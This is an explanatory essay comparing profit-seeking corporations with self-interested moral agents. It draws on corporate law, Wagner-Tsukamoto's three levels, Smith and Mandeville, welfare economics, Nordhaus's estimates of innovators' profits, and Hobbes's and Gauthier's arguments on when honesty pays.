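# Corporations as a model of instrumental moral agency: how profit-seeking firms do good, and where the comparison with moral agents fails

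## The comparison between profit-seeking firms and self-interested moral agents

Firms exist to make a profit, but they also do much of what morality requires of people. They make things that others need, keep their promises and obey the law. Writers in business ethics and economics therefore compare profit-seeking firms with self-interested people who behave well because it benefits them. The comparison matters in practice because societies rely on firms for food, medicine and work. It also raises the philosophical question of what being moral requires beyond behaving well.

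A vaccine company whose owners and managers care only about profit can still save lives. They invest in a vaccine because they expect governments to buy it, run careful trials because regulators will not approve it otherwise, and deliver what they promised because the buyer could sue. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the vaccines cost $79.4 billion to develop and deliver and produced benefits worth between $6.43 trillion and $64.3 trillion. The range covers two ways of valuing health, by what people would pay to lower their risk of dying and by what health systems give up to gain a year of healthy life. The epidemiological study on which the paper drew had estimated that vaccination averted 14 to 20 million deaths in that first year. The manufacturers may have had motives besides profit, but the same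 doses would have saved as many lives if they had not.

Each part of this story has a counterpart in the life of a self-interested person. Profit corresponds to self-interest, and making a useful product lawfully corresponds to moral behaviour such as helping a neighbour or telling the truth. Markets and courts correspond to pressure from other people. A firm loses buyers to a rival much as a liar loses friends, and a fine deters a firm much as it deters a careless driver.

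### What a corporation is

Most large firms are corporations. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, identify five features that business corporations have in every jurisdiction: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors.

Legal personality lets a corporation own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its assets are separate from those of its owners, the shareholders. A shareholder's personal creditors cannot seize the company's laboratories, and shareholders cannot withdraw part of the company's assets at will, though they can usually sell their shares. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the managers. Under limited liability, if the company cannot pay its debts, shareholders lose what they invested, but the company's creditors have no claim on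 their houses or savings. Armour and colleagues defend this rule for lenders and suppliers, who can adjust their terms to the risk. They doubt that the same reasons hold for people the company injures, who had no chance to bargain.

These arrangements already weaken the comparison somewhat. A selfish person who cuts a corner takes both the gain and the punishment. In a corporation, directors and managers decide, shareholders receive the profit, and limited liability can leave creditors or victims with part of a very large loss. Armour and colleagues count the conflict between managers and shareholders among the three main problems that corporate law has to contain. "The firm's self-interest" therefore refers to an alignment of different people's interests that corporate law is meant to create but does not always achieve.

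Legal personality also doesn't make a corporation a person in any richer sense. Armour and colleagues treat the phrase as a handy label for a set of rules about assets, authority and lawsuits. They see no functional reason to infer that corporations have other attributes of persons, such as civil rights. For example, the vaccine maker's power to sign contracts in its own name is no evidence that it has a conscience.

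The firm that seeks only profit is also an idealisation. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) rejected the idea that corporate law obliges companies to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else". The case concerned family-owned companies whose owners objected on religious grounds to insuring certain contraceptives. With their owners' approval, companies give to charity or spend more on pollution control than the law requires. By 2014, over half of the American states recognised the "benefit corporation", a legal form that combines profit with a public purpose. The idealisation probably fits large listed companies better than family firms. The Court thought it improbable that unrelated shareholders would agree to run a company on shared religious beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* entry, the dominant view in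 business schools and the business world is that managers should serve shareholders, usually by maximising their wealth.

### Moral agents and instrumental reasons

A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Ordinary adults are moral agents, but newborn babies are not, although other people can wrong them.

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps to achieve a further end. The vaccine maker has an instrumental reason to check each batch, since a contaminated one would reduce its sales and bring lawsuits. A nurse who checks a vial for the patient's sake has instrumental reasons too, for instance to catch the bus to the clinic, so having such reasons does not make someone selfish. The difference is that her reasons ultimately serve the patient, while those of a profit-only firm ultimately serve its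 own gain.

In ordinary circumstances, an observer could not tell the firm and the nurse apart. The difference appears when good conduct stops being profitable. If a cheaper, laxer check would never be discovered, the firm has no reason to carry out the strict one, but the nurse still does. Immanuel Kant drew the same contrast with his example of a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because it is good for business.

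"Instrumental moral agency" here means doing what is morally right because it serves some other end, such as profit. The phrase is descriptive and not an established term in philosophy or economics. A firm may act in this way whether or not it is a moral agent in the full sense, so the word "agency" should not be taken to imply that it is one. Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, complain that scholars and jurists too often treat corporate moral agency as a means to their own ends, and reduce it to "subtle semantics, attenuated fictions, and poor analogies". The comparison between a firm and a self-interested person is also an analogy, and could easily become a poor one.

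### Good results, incentives and agency

People who praise the profit-seeking firm often fail to separate three claims that each need their own support: that profit-seeking has good results, that incentives explain those results, and that the firm is therefore some kind of moral agent.

Whether profit-seeking has good results is a factual question, and the answer can vary by industry. The Covid-19 figures show that vaccines did immense good, but not why companies made them. A company might do good by luck, or because its chief scientist badly wants to cure people.

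If incentives explain the good a firm does, then the firm made vaccines because they were profitable, and would have made something else if that had been more profitable. This explanation works best where incentives are aligned, so that the act that benefits the agent most is also best for others. For vaccines, the alignment was only partial. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, estimated that raising the capacity available in January 2021 from two billion to three billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion to society. At $15 a dose, the firms' additional revenue was about $30 billion, or less than two cents for every dollar of benefit. A firm that seeks only profit would weigh the cost of another factory against its own added revenue, not the full benefit to society. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19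 and future pandemics*, conclude that drug companies are unlikely to have private incentives to invest at the scale and speed that would be best for society.

Governments filled part of the gap. Ahuja and colleagues advise buyers who want vaccines sooner to fund manufacturing capacity directly and carry most of the risk of failure, while keeping some direct incentives for the firms. Benjamin and colleagues describe how public money did pay for research during the pandemic, and how governments signed advance purchase agreements that removed much of the risk of private production. So even if every manufacturer had cared only about profit, profit wouldn't fully explain the lives saved, because public officials with other aims helped make the vaccines profitable. Similarly, a self-interested person may behave well only within arrangements that less self-interested people maintain.

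Doing good in response to incentives is not enough to make a firm a moral agent. A guide dog that works for biscuits also responds to incentives and does its owner a great deal of good, but nobody calls it a moral agent for that reason. Nor does moral agency imply doing good. If firms are moral agents, a firm that poisons a river is as much a moral agent as one that makes vaccines, since blame presupposes agency just as praise does. Everyday language doesn't settle whether firms are moral agents either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "BP harmed the environment" seems to assign responsibility to the company, but may be a metaphor or a short way of referring to certain people who work there.

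Philosophers who regard firms as moral agents do so on other grounds, chiefly that organisations reach decisions and form plans of their own. Whether firms are moral agents affects what the public may ask of them. Hess (2025), in *Corporate Moral Responsibility vs. Corporate Social Responsibility*, holds that questions about what firms owe to those around them are essentially questions about moral responsibility. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues instead that treating corporations as moral agents is itself a mistake, and blames that mistake for the weakness of the movement for corporate social responsibility. Even if a corporation is a moral agent, *Corporate Moral Credit* observes, it may not act from the right kinds of motives.

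### Wagner-Tsukamoto's three levels

Sigmund Wagner-Tsukamoto's *An Economic Approach to Business Ethics* (2005) sorts the good that firms do into three levels, according to how it comes about. His *Moral Agency, Profits and the Firm* (2007) uses these levels to revise the economist Milton Friedman's doctrine that a firm's only social responsibility is to increase its profits within the rules. The scheme assumes self-interest throughout as a tool for analysis, not as a description of human nature or as advice on how to behave.

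| Level of "moral agency" | What the firm does | Does the firm intend the moral conduct? | Part of the comparison it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: passive, unintended | Competes for profit | No | Useful products, under pressure from the market |
| Two: passive, intended | Obeys rules that bind all its competitors | Yes, as compliance | Lawful conduct, under pressure from the courts |
| Three: active, intended | Does more than the law requires, where others will pay for it | Yes, voluntarily | Decency beyond duty that earns a return |

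Wagner-Tsukamoto uses "moral agency" far more loosely than most philosophers do, since at level one the term covers good that the firm never intended. The defence is that an outcome ethics judges conduct by its results, so motives are irrelevant. Wagner-Tsukamoto concedes that the choice between an outcome ethics and a motive ethics is somewhat arbitrary. But even under an outcome ethics, a firm can do the right thing by making vaccines without being able to act on moral reasons or answer for its conduct. The levels are more useful as an account of the different ways profit can coincide with good conduct.

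At level one the vaccine maker improves health, creates jobs and raises living standards without aiming at any of these. Adam Smith described this effect with the image of an invisible hand. Competition also limits the good a firm can do at this level. A company that takes on moral costs its rivals avoid has less money for research or for a bad year, and over time competition tends to drive it out of the market. Wagner-Tsukamoto cites the eventual failure of charitable religious employers such as the Quakers, whose sincerity few would question. Donating spare profits doesn't solve the problem for long, because tougher competition removes those profits.

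Legal rules can remove this handicap. When every manufacturer has to run the same safety trials, they all bear the cost, and complying puts none of them at a disadvantage. On Wagner-Tsukamoto's account, a self-interested firm will obey a costly rule only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. The firm's intention at level two can be limited to following the rule on trials. Its managers need not care about the patients the rule protects.

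Level three depends on what Wagner-Tsukamoto calls ethical capital: the willingness and ability of customers, investors or workers to pay for conduct above the legal minimum. Some shoppers pay more for organic food, and some investors accept lower returns from a company whose conduct they approve of. Wagner-Tsukamoto's examples of firms that rely on such support are The Body Shop, the cleaning-products company Ecover and fair-trade organisations such as Cafédirect. The human counterpart is someone who is generous partly because generous people are better liked. The difficulty is that the scheme sets motives aside, so it puts a founder who cares about farmers on the same level as a manager who has only spotted a profitable niche, if they run identical companies.

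Conduct at level three still has to cover its costs. Wagner-Tsukamoto appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can". A bystander has a duty to jump in after a drowning person only if the bystander can swim, and on this view a firm that would go bankrupt by doing good is like a bystander who can't swim. How often firms reach level three is uncertain. For *Consumer Ethics in Japan*, Wagner-Tsukamoto (2013) interviewed grocery and retail managers and found that Japanese firms mostly stayed at the two lower levels.

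Ethical capital also favours people with money. A firm's stakeholders are the people it affects or depends on, and Wagner-Tsukamoto's approach gives priority to those who can damage the firm by withdrawing their support. A country too poor to buy vaccines can't damage the manufacturer this way, however many lives are at stake. It has to rely on someone richer to pay on its behalf, as buyers of fair-trade coffee do for the farmers.

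## How competition turns the pursuit of profit into benefits for customers

At the lowest of Wagner-Tsukamoto's levels, a firm benefits its customers without intending to. Two eighteenth-century writers made this idea famous, though later readers often credit both with more than they claimed. In the modern version, the desire for profit gives firms a reason to make things people will buy, and to make them cheaply. Competition then forces firms to pass much of the savings on to customers.

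### Mandeville's bees and Smith's merchants

In 1705 Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch-born physician working in London, published *The Grumbling Hive*, a poem about a rich community of bees that ruins itself by rooting out vice. He reprinted it in 1714 with a set of essays as *The Fable of the Bees*, subtitled "Private Vices, Publick Benefits". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*, he used the poem to ridicule the belief that social order and prosperity come from benevolence or virtue.

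The paradox depends partly on Mandeville's strict idea of virtue, which requires self-denial. A draper who sells good cloth to get rich denies himself nothing, so by this standard his trade isn't virtuous, however useful it is. Adam Smith later objected that Mandeville treated every passion as wholly vicious, so that even wearing a clean shirt counted as a luxury.

In Mandeville's account, vice does good mainly because proud and envious people buy luxuries, which gives other people work. Nothing in this account makes prices fall. Mandeville also didn't think that vice would produce benefits unaided. One of his essays closes with the qualification that private vices may become public benefits "by the dextrous Management of a skilful Politician" (Liberty Fund, 2020). Self-interested people can safely specialise and trade only once laws protect people and property.

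He also took an ungenerous view of who should benefit. He held that the poorest people in a flourishing country live more comfortably than the richest in an undeveloped one, but argued that the state gains when labourers stay uneducated and spend everything they earn, because he believed only need would make them work.

Smith's two best-known passages on self-interest both come from *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), but they belong to different arguments. The butcher, the brewer and the baker appear in the chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, where Smith explains why people specialise. He argues that people in a civilised society need help from far more people than they could befriend in a lifetime, so they cannot rely on kindness alone for dinner. Offering the butcher something he wants in return works better. Once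 people can count on such exchanges, each can concentrate on one trade, like the hunter who finds that he gets more venison by making bows for others than by hunting.

Smith says that customers cannot expect to live on the benevolence of butchers, not that butchers lack benevolence or would be better off without it. He doesn't mention competition in this passage. The only baker in a remote village also sells bread out of self-interest but can charge a high price for it, so self-interest alone doesn't explain why bread is cheap.

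The invisible hand appears much later, in *Of Restraints Upon the Importation from Foreign Countries*, a chapter against mercantilism, the doctrine that a country should tax imports and try to sell more abroad than it buys. Smith's opponents wanted the state to steer investment towards domestic industry by keeping foreign goods out. He replies that merchants already prefer to invest at home when profits are about equal, because they can keep an eye on their money and know the people and the local laws. They also look for the industry whose output will sell for most. They do both for their own security and gain, but they unintentionally raise the nation's income. To show the cost of overriding such choices, Smith points out that Scots could use hothouses to make very good wine, but at about thirty times the expense of importing it.

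Readers can dispute how general Smith meant this claim to be, because his wording varies. He writes that a merchant who pursues his own interest "frequently" promotes society's, and that the merchant's lack of intent to do so is not "always" worse for society. A few paragraphs earlier, however, he writes that studying one's own advantage leads "naturally, or rather necessarily" to the use of capital that is best for society.

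Smith did not claim that everything merchants do for profit is good for the public. In the same chapter, he names merchants and manufacturers as the people who gain most from import restrictions. Lobbying for a monopoly is also a way to pursue one's own interest, but it makes customers pay more. AdamSmithWorks' *Guidebook to the Wealth of Nations* reads this part of the book as an attack on special interests that capture legislation at their fellow citizens' expense. So Smith thought the benefits of self-interest depended on the opportunities open to merchants, and that governments often gave them the wrong ones.

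### A firm that cuts its costs

An example can separate the effect of the desire for profit from the effect of competition. Suppose that customers will buy Q = 20 − P units of a product each year, where P is the price, so they buy 10 units at a price of 10 and none at a price of 20. Several firms can make the product at a cost of 10 per unit, which includes an ordinary return on their owners' money. Competition keeps the price at 10, because any firm that charged more would lose its customers.

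Some of those customers would have paid nearly 20 and others barely more than 10. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid in total, minus what they did pay. On a graph, it is the triangle between the demand curve and the price, with an area of ½ × 10 × 10 = 50.

One firm now finds a way to make the product for 6. It sets its price a fraction below 10, takes the whole market and earns nearly 4 on each of about 10 units, or roughly 40 a year. Customers have gained almost nothing so far, since they still pay about 10.

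The inventor's rivals have lost their sales and can see how much it is making, so they copy its method. The firms then undercut one another to win customers until the price reaches 6, below which they would sell at a loss. Customers now buy 14 units, the inventor's extra profit is gone, and consumer surplus has risen by 48 to ½ × 14 × 14 = 98. Of that gain, 40 is the saving on the 10 units that people were already buying, and 8 comes from 4 additional units, bought by people who valued the product at more than 6 but less than 10.

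| Situation | Price | Units sold | Extra profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms have a cost of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| One firm has a cost of 6 | just under 10 | about 10 | about 40 | about 50 |
| All firms have a cost of 6 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 98 |
| A single firm with a cost of 6 and no possible rivals | 13 | 7 | 49 | 24.5 |

The last row shows what profit-seeking leads to without competition. A firm with no possible rivals would charge 13, the most profitable price, and its customers would be worse off than before the invention, when rival firms were selling at 10. Such a firm still has a reason to cut its costs. At a cost of 10 it would have charged 15 and earned 25, so the better method nearly doubles its profit, but it passes on to customers only 2 of the 4 it saves on each unit.

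The desire for profit gives somebody a reason to look for the cheaper method, though an engineer who hates waste might have found the same one. It also gives rivals a reason to copy the invention. But no firm wants the price to fall to 6. They would all prefer to go on selling at 10, and if they could agree to do so, they would share the 40 among themselves. Customers receive the 40 because each firm gains by undercutting the others. A self-interested person is in much the same position when they do favours for a neighbour who might otherwise turn to someone more obliging.

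Competition can also come too soon. Suppose the research cost 30. If rivals take a year to copy the method, the inventor earns 40 and makes a profit. If they take six months, the inventor earns only 20 and would have been better off not doing the research, even though customers would have gained 48 every year from then on. Patents exist partly to lengthen this delay. They keep prices up for a time to encourage more inventions, whose prices can fall later.

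### The first welfare theorem

The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics resembles Smith's argument, although it rests on assumptions he never set out. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave it its modern form in 1951. According to the theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which the amounts people want to buy match the amounts firms want to sell, when all of them do the best they can for themselves at those prices. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

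The theorem holds only under demanding conditions:

- Buyers and sellers take prices as given, because none of them is large enough to influence prices.
- Everyone knows what they are buying and selling.
- There is a market for everything that people care about, including future deliveries and insurance against risks.
- No one's production or consumption imposes costs or benefits on others outside the market, as pollution does.
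- People always want a little more of something, so they don't leave money unused.

The proof starts by supposing that some other arrangement would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That person must have been unable to afford the better bundle of goods at market prices, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought something slightly better. Added together, the new bundles are therefore worth more at market prices than the old ones. But firms were already making as much profit as they could at those prices, so no feasible plan of production could be worth more, and the supposed improvement is impossible. The proof depends on self-interest, because it assumes that people and firms pursue their own advantage, and on competition, because it assumes that they all face the same prices, which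 none of them can control.

In the example, once a method exists to make the product for 6, the efficient price is 6. At a price of 10, some people go without the product even though they value it at more than it costs to make.

Real markets never satisfy all five conditions. Economists call the resulting shortfalls market failures, and the philosopher Joseph Heath derives firms' moral duties from them. A market that nearly meets the conditions may still be far from efficient. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition fails and nobody can fix it, meeting the others may make the outcome worse. For example, a polluting monopolist charges too much and so sells less. If rivals enter and the price falls, customers buy more and factories pollute more.

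Even a market that met every condition could be unjust. If one person owned nearly everything and the rest had barely enough to live on, the outcome could still be Pareto efficient, because any transfer to the poor would leave the owner with less. The theorem holds whatever people own at the start, whether they earned, stole or inherited it.

An efficient outcome can also leave urgent needs unmet. Demand in the example reflects only what people are willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have. If the product is a medicine priced at 6, a rich customer with a mild complaint who would pay 15 adds 9 to consumer surplus. A dying patient who can raise only 5 adds nothing and goes without, and the outcome is still efficient. Smith saw a version of this problem in the beggar, who buys food and lodging as other people do, but only with money given to him out of charity.

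Some people can also lose on the way to an efficient outcome. When the price falls from 10 to 6, customers gain 48 and the inventor loses 40. The total rises by 8, but not everybody would accept the change. A rival that fails to copy the method may close, and its workers may lose their jobs. Economists who call the change an improvement usually mean that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but nothing in the market makes the winners pay.

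### How much innovators keep

The example assumes that rivals eventually copy the whole invention, but how far this happens in a real economy has to be measured. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total gains from innovation in the United States between 1948 and 2001. "Schumpeterian profits", named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are profits from innovation above the ordinary return on investment and risk.

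His model starts from the same kind of cost-cutting. If an innovation lowers the cost of a product from C₀ to C₁, the innovator charges

P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁),

where α is the share of the saving that the innovator keeps at first. In the example above, α is close to 1 just after the invention and 0 once rivals have caught up. Nordhaus's central estimate for the American economy is 0.07, which would put the inventor's price at 6.28 in the first year rather than just under 10.

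This share then shrinks as patents expire and competitors imitate the product or bring out better ones. A share that starts at α falls to αe^(−λθ) after θ years, where λ is the rate of erosion. If λ is 0.20, a share that starts at 7 percent falls to about 2.6 percent after five years and below 1 percent after ten.

At Nordhaus's discount rate of 10 percent a year, an innovation that saves $100 a year forever is worth $100 ÷ 0.10 = $1,000 today. The innovator's share starts at $7 a year and erodes by 20 percent a year, so it is worth $7 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20), or about $23, which is 2.3 percent of the total.

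Nordhaus also assumes that the economy grows by 3 percent a year. If the savings grow at that rate too, more of their value lies in later years, when the innovator's share has almost gone, and the same calculation gives 1.8 percent. His 2.2 percent lies between these two results. He does not give a formula for this step, so it is hard to tell exactly how he treated growth. His estimates range from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

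The 7 percent comes from comparing profit margins with productivity growth in American business outside farming. If innovators kept most of the savings from their innovations, margins should widen noticeably when productivity grows quickly, but they widened only slightly. Nordhaus concluded that American capitalism reduces innovators' profits so much that they barely show up in the national figures.

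One weakness of the method is that Nordhaus could not estimate the rate of erosion and the initial share together, so he assumed a rate of 20 percent, which he considered consistent with data on how long firms keep renewing their patents. With rates from 10 to 40 percent and different versions of the equation, the initial share ranges from about 1.5 to nearly 21 percent. The final figure varies much less, because a high initial share goes with fast erosion. In the simple calculation without growth, it ranges from about 0.8 to 4.2 percent, which is somewhat wider than Nordhaus's own range. Even at the high end, innovators would keep less than a twentieth of the gains.

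A more serious problem is the business cycle, because productivity and profits both rise in booms, even without innovation. When Nordhaus tried to estimate how quickly profits erode, he got negative rates, which make no sense, and he blamed the cycle. The same distortion could affect his main estimates. As a partial check, he repeated them with ten-year averages, which smooth out much of the cycle. The initial share came out at 9 to 10 percent, which is higher than the 6 to 8 percent in the yearly data but still small.

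The estimate also excludes the ordinary return that firms earn on their research spending, so innovators receive more than 2.2 percent for their work. Some American productivity growth came from ideas developed abroad, and the profits on those ideas may not appear in American margins. Productivity statistics can miss much of the value of entirely new products, so the figure is probably more reliable for cheaper ways of making familiar goods. Nordhaus measured the profit that firms kept. His conclusion that customers received nearly all the rest depends on his model, in which any saving the innovator doesn't keep lowers the price. The estimate doesn't identify which customers gained.

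The 2.2 percent figure is also an average for the whole economy, and industries differ widely. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge much for it, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let producers keep a large part of the gains. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much a drug company keeps, at least until its patents expire.

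High profits are poor evidence of innovation. Nordhaus estimates that Schumpeterian profits, which firms earn by innovating, made up only 3.8 percent of corporate profits in the period he studied. The rest included ordinary returns on capital and profits from monopoly power, which a firm may earn by keeping prices high. Judging whether a profitable firm has benefited its customers therefore requires looking at how it made the profit.

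Nordhaus revised the study the following year as *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), adding estimates for major industries, and reached the same overall conclusion. The new title refers to investors in the technology boom of the late 1990s, who hoped for profit and funded a great deal of innovation that never repaid them. In his view, they expected new companies to keep far more of the value they created than competition would allow. In the 2004 paper, he had calculated how such expectations would affect market value. If internet and computer firms could keep 90 percent of the gains from a burst of innovation, their market value would rise by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep 7 percent, it would rise by about $410 billion.

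ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, describes a more recent study that counted spillovers, the benefits of innovation that reach other firms and later inventors. The study found that every dollar invested in innovation yields at least four dollars in social benefits, and possibly as much as twenty. These figures do not directly update Nordhaus's 2.2 percent, because they compare benefits with costs and do not show who receives the benefits, but they are compatible with it. Investors who recovered their dollar with only an ordinary return would receive between 5 and 25 percent of the benefits, and Nordhaus leaves out this share because he counts only profit above an ordinary return.

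## When honesty pays: repeated dealing and reputation

Competition lets buyers compare prices before they pay, but buyers often learn only afterwards whether they got what the seller promised. Philosophers have long asked why a self-interested person who has already been paid should keep a promise, and economists ask the same about firms. Both usually answer that cheats lose the chance to deal with people later. This deters cheating only if other people can find out about it and the cheat has enough to lose.

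### Hobbes and the Foole

In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* in *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes presents a character called the Foole, who doubts that injustice is always unreasonable. Hobbes defines injustice as the failure to perform a covenant, an agreement in which at least one side trusts the other to act later. The Foole accepts this definition but argues that because everyone has to look after their own survival and contentment, it makes sense to keep agreements when that helps and to break them when it doesn't. The temptation to break them is greatest when the gain would put the winner beyond retaliation, as when an heir kills the king and takes the throne.

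Hobbes first limits the dispute to agreements in which the other side has already performed, as when a merchant has received the goods and still owes the money, or in which a state can force people to perform. If neither side has any assurance that the other will perform, he sees no valid covenant to break.

Hobbes then argues that breaking such an agreement is unreasonable even for someone who cares only about himself. We should judge a choice by what the person could foresee, so a cheat who escapes through luck has still chosen badly. Where no government protects people, nobody survives without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in a group only if the others misjudge him, and he cannot count on that. As for the stolen throne, Hobbes replies that rebels cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that those who do teach others to overthrow them the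 same way.

This reply works best against a Foole who says what he thinks. Hobbes writes of a man who "declares" that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, and Hobbes treats breaking a covenant as such a declaration. But the Foole speaks mainly "in his heart". If he keeps nearly all his agreements and breaks one only when anyone is unlikely to notice, he gives his allies no warning. The reply also depends on very high stakes. Hobbes's cheat risks his life, so even a small chance of exposure could outweigh a large gain, whereas a dairy that waters its milk risks losing only some customers.

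Hobbes did not think that prudent honesty makes a person just. In his view, a man who avoids wrongdoing out of fear is still unrighteous, because "his will is not framed by the justice, but by the apparent benefit".

### Gauthier's conditional cooperators

The philosopher David Gauthier looked for an answer to the Foole that would hold even between strangers who meet only once. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he uses "egoist" to mean roughly anyone who always chooses the action that best serves their own aims, whatever those are. He grants that egoists do well in a perfectly competitive market, where they need not guess how others will respond to them. Outside such markets, the best choice often depends on what other people will do, and their choices depend on what they expect in return.

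Gauthier illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each show one side of a coin.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | A gains $2, B gains $2 | A loses $3, B gains $3 |
| A shows tails | A gains $3, B loses $3 | A gains $1, B gains $1 |

If B shows heads, A earns $3 by showing tails and $2 by showing heads. If B shows tails, A earns $1 by showing tails and loses $3 by showing heads. So A does better by showing tails whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two egoists therefore show tails and earn $1 each, although they could have earned $2 each by both showing heads. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A supplier and a buyer are in one when the supplier could skimp on quality, the buyer could withhold payment, and both would still prefer a deal in which neither cheats to one in which both do.

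An egoist can reply that he has made no mistake, because no other choice would have earned him more given what the other player did. Gauthier answers that the egoist's way of choosing affects the opportunities he gets. If people can tell that he will show tails, they will show tails too.

A conditional cooperator, by contrast, shows heads to a partner she expects to show heads, and tails to anyone else. In later work Gauthier called her a "constrained maximiser" and the egoist a "straightforward maximiser". *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) explains that which of them does better depends on whether people can recognise each other's dispositions. Suppose that half of all players are conditional cooperators. If they showed heads to egoists as well as to each other, an egoist could expect ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = $2 from a random encounter. Even a cooperator who spotted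 every egoist would expect only ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = $1.50. But if recognition is perfect, cooperators show every egoist tails, so an egoist earns $1 every time, while a cooperator still expects $1.50.

A self-interested person who could choose her own character would therefore choose to be a conditional cooperator. Gauthier calls this choice the egoist's last act as an egoist, because afterwards she will pass up the extra dollar she could gain by cheating another cooperator. He admits that she might sometimes do better by only pretending to have changed, but he thinks other people may be too good at detecting the pretence, or the strain of keeping it up may be too great.

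In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he dropped the assumption that people can read one another perfectly. He supposed that they are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions with better accuracy than guesswork but not with certainty. Three quantities now matter:

- s is the share of conditional cooperators in the population.
- p is the chance that two cooperators recognise each other when they meet.
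- q is the chance that a cooperator who meets an egoist takes him for a cooperator, while he sees what she is.

Everyone can expect at least $1 unless somebody cheats them. In the coin game, successful cooperation adds $1 to that, being cheated takes away $4, and cheating a cooperator adds $2. The expected payoffs are therefore

cooperator: 1 + sp − 4(1 − s)q

egoist: 1 + 2sq

and the cooperator does better if

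p/q > 2 + 4(1 − s)/s.

When half the population cooperates, p must be more than six times q for cooperators to do better than egoists. If cooperators recognise each other 80 percent of the time and egoists fool them 10 percent of the time, a cooperator expects $1.20 and an egoist $1.10. If egoists fool them 20 percent of the time, the cooperator's expectation falls to $1.00 and the egoist's rises to $1.20. The required ratio is lower when more people cooperate. When nine people in ten cooperate, p has to be only about 2.4 times q. When one in ten does, it has to be 38 times q, so even cooperators who always recognised each other would do worse than egoists if egoists fooled them more than about 3 percent of the time. Gauthier's argument therefore gives people a good reason to stay honest when most others are honest, but the reason is much weaker when few others are.

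Joseph Heath argues in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) that the condition is more demanding than Gauthier suggests. Players must be able to detect dispositions, but everyone must also know how well everyone else can do this, and know that the others know it. Franssen objects in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) that the calculation suits a single newcomer who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the others also choose their dispositions rationally, each has to predict what the rest will choose, and two rational players would both become conditional cooperators only under very demanding assumptions.

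### How much the future is worth

Economists usually explain honesty between self-interested parties by repetition, which requires no insight into character. Suppose two players repeat the coin game with no known end. Each shows heads until the other shows tails, and shows tails from then on. A player who cheats earns $3 rather than $2 in the current round, but $1 rather than $2 in every later round. Anyone who gives reasonable weight to the future will not cheat. Gauthier thought that enforcing agreements from outside would always use up some of the benefits of cooperation. Heath replies that a threat to stop cooperating uses up none of them, since rational players never have to carry it out.

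The same comparison applies to a firm. Let G be what the firm gains once by cheating, π the yearly profit it will lose from the following year onwards, and r the interest rate at which it weighs future money against present money. The firm stays honest if

G ≤ π/r.

The right-hand side is the present value of the lost profits. A deposit of π/r would pay π in interest every year forever, so losing that income is as bad as losing the deposit. If π is 10, the future profits are worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 at an interest rate of 5 percent, but only 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40 at 25 percent. A firm that could gain 100 by cheating would stay honest at the lower rate and cheat at the higher one, even with the same customers, product and managers.

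A high r can represent several kinds of impatience. A firm close to bankruptcy may not survive to earn next year's profits, and a manager who will leave in the spring with a bonus has little reason to protect those profits. Future profits also deter cheating less if customers may learn of it late or never. The table shows the largest gain the firm would give up to keep its yearly 10.

| When customers learn of the cheating | Interest rate 5 percent | Interest rate 25 percent |
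|---|---|---|
| Within the year, for certain | 200 | 40 |
| Within the year, with a chance of one in four, and otherwise never | 50 | 10 |
| For certain, but ten years later | 123 | 4 |

The ten-year delay cuts the figure by nearly 40 percent for the patient firm and by about 90 percent for the impatient one. This matters for products whose faults take years to appear, such as building materials or pensions.

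Repeated dealing doesn't keep the two sides honest if both know which deal will be the last. Both will cheat in that deal because neither has future business to lose. Good conduct in the deal before it then earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. Real firms seldom know their last day of business far ahead, though a shop holding a closing-down sale does. Repeated dealing also works only if partners can tell who cheated. Heath notes how different a repeated game would be if the players received their money in sealed envelopes and learned only the total paid out. Similarly, a customer who gets food poisoning after eating at four restaurants may not know which one to blame.

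### The price premium as a bond

The condition G ≤ π/r fails in perfectly competitive markets, where firms earn only an ordinary return on their owners' money. A firm that loses its customers can invest its money elsewhere at the same return, so π is zero and any gain from cheating is enough to tempt it.

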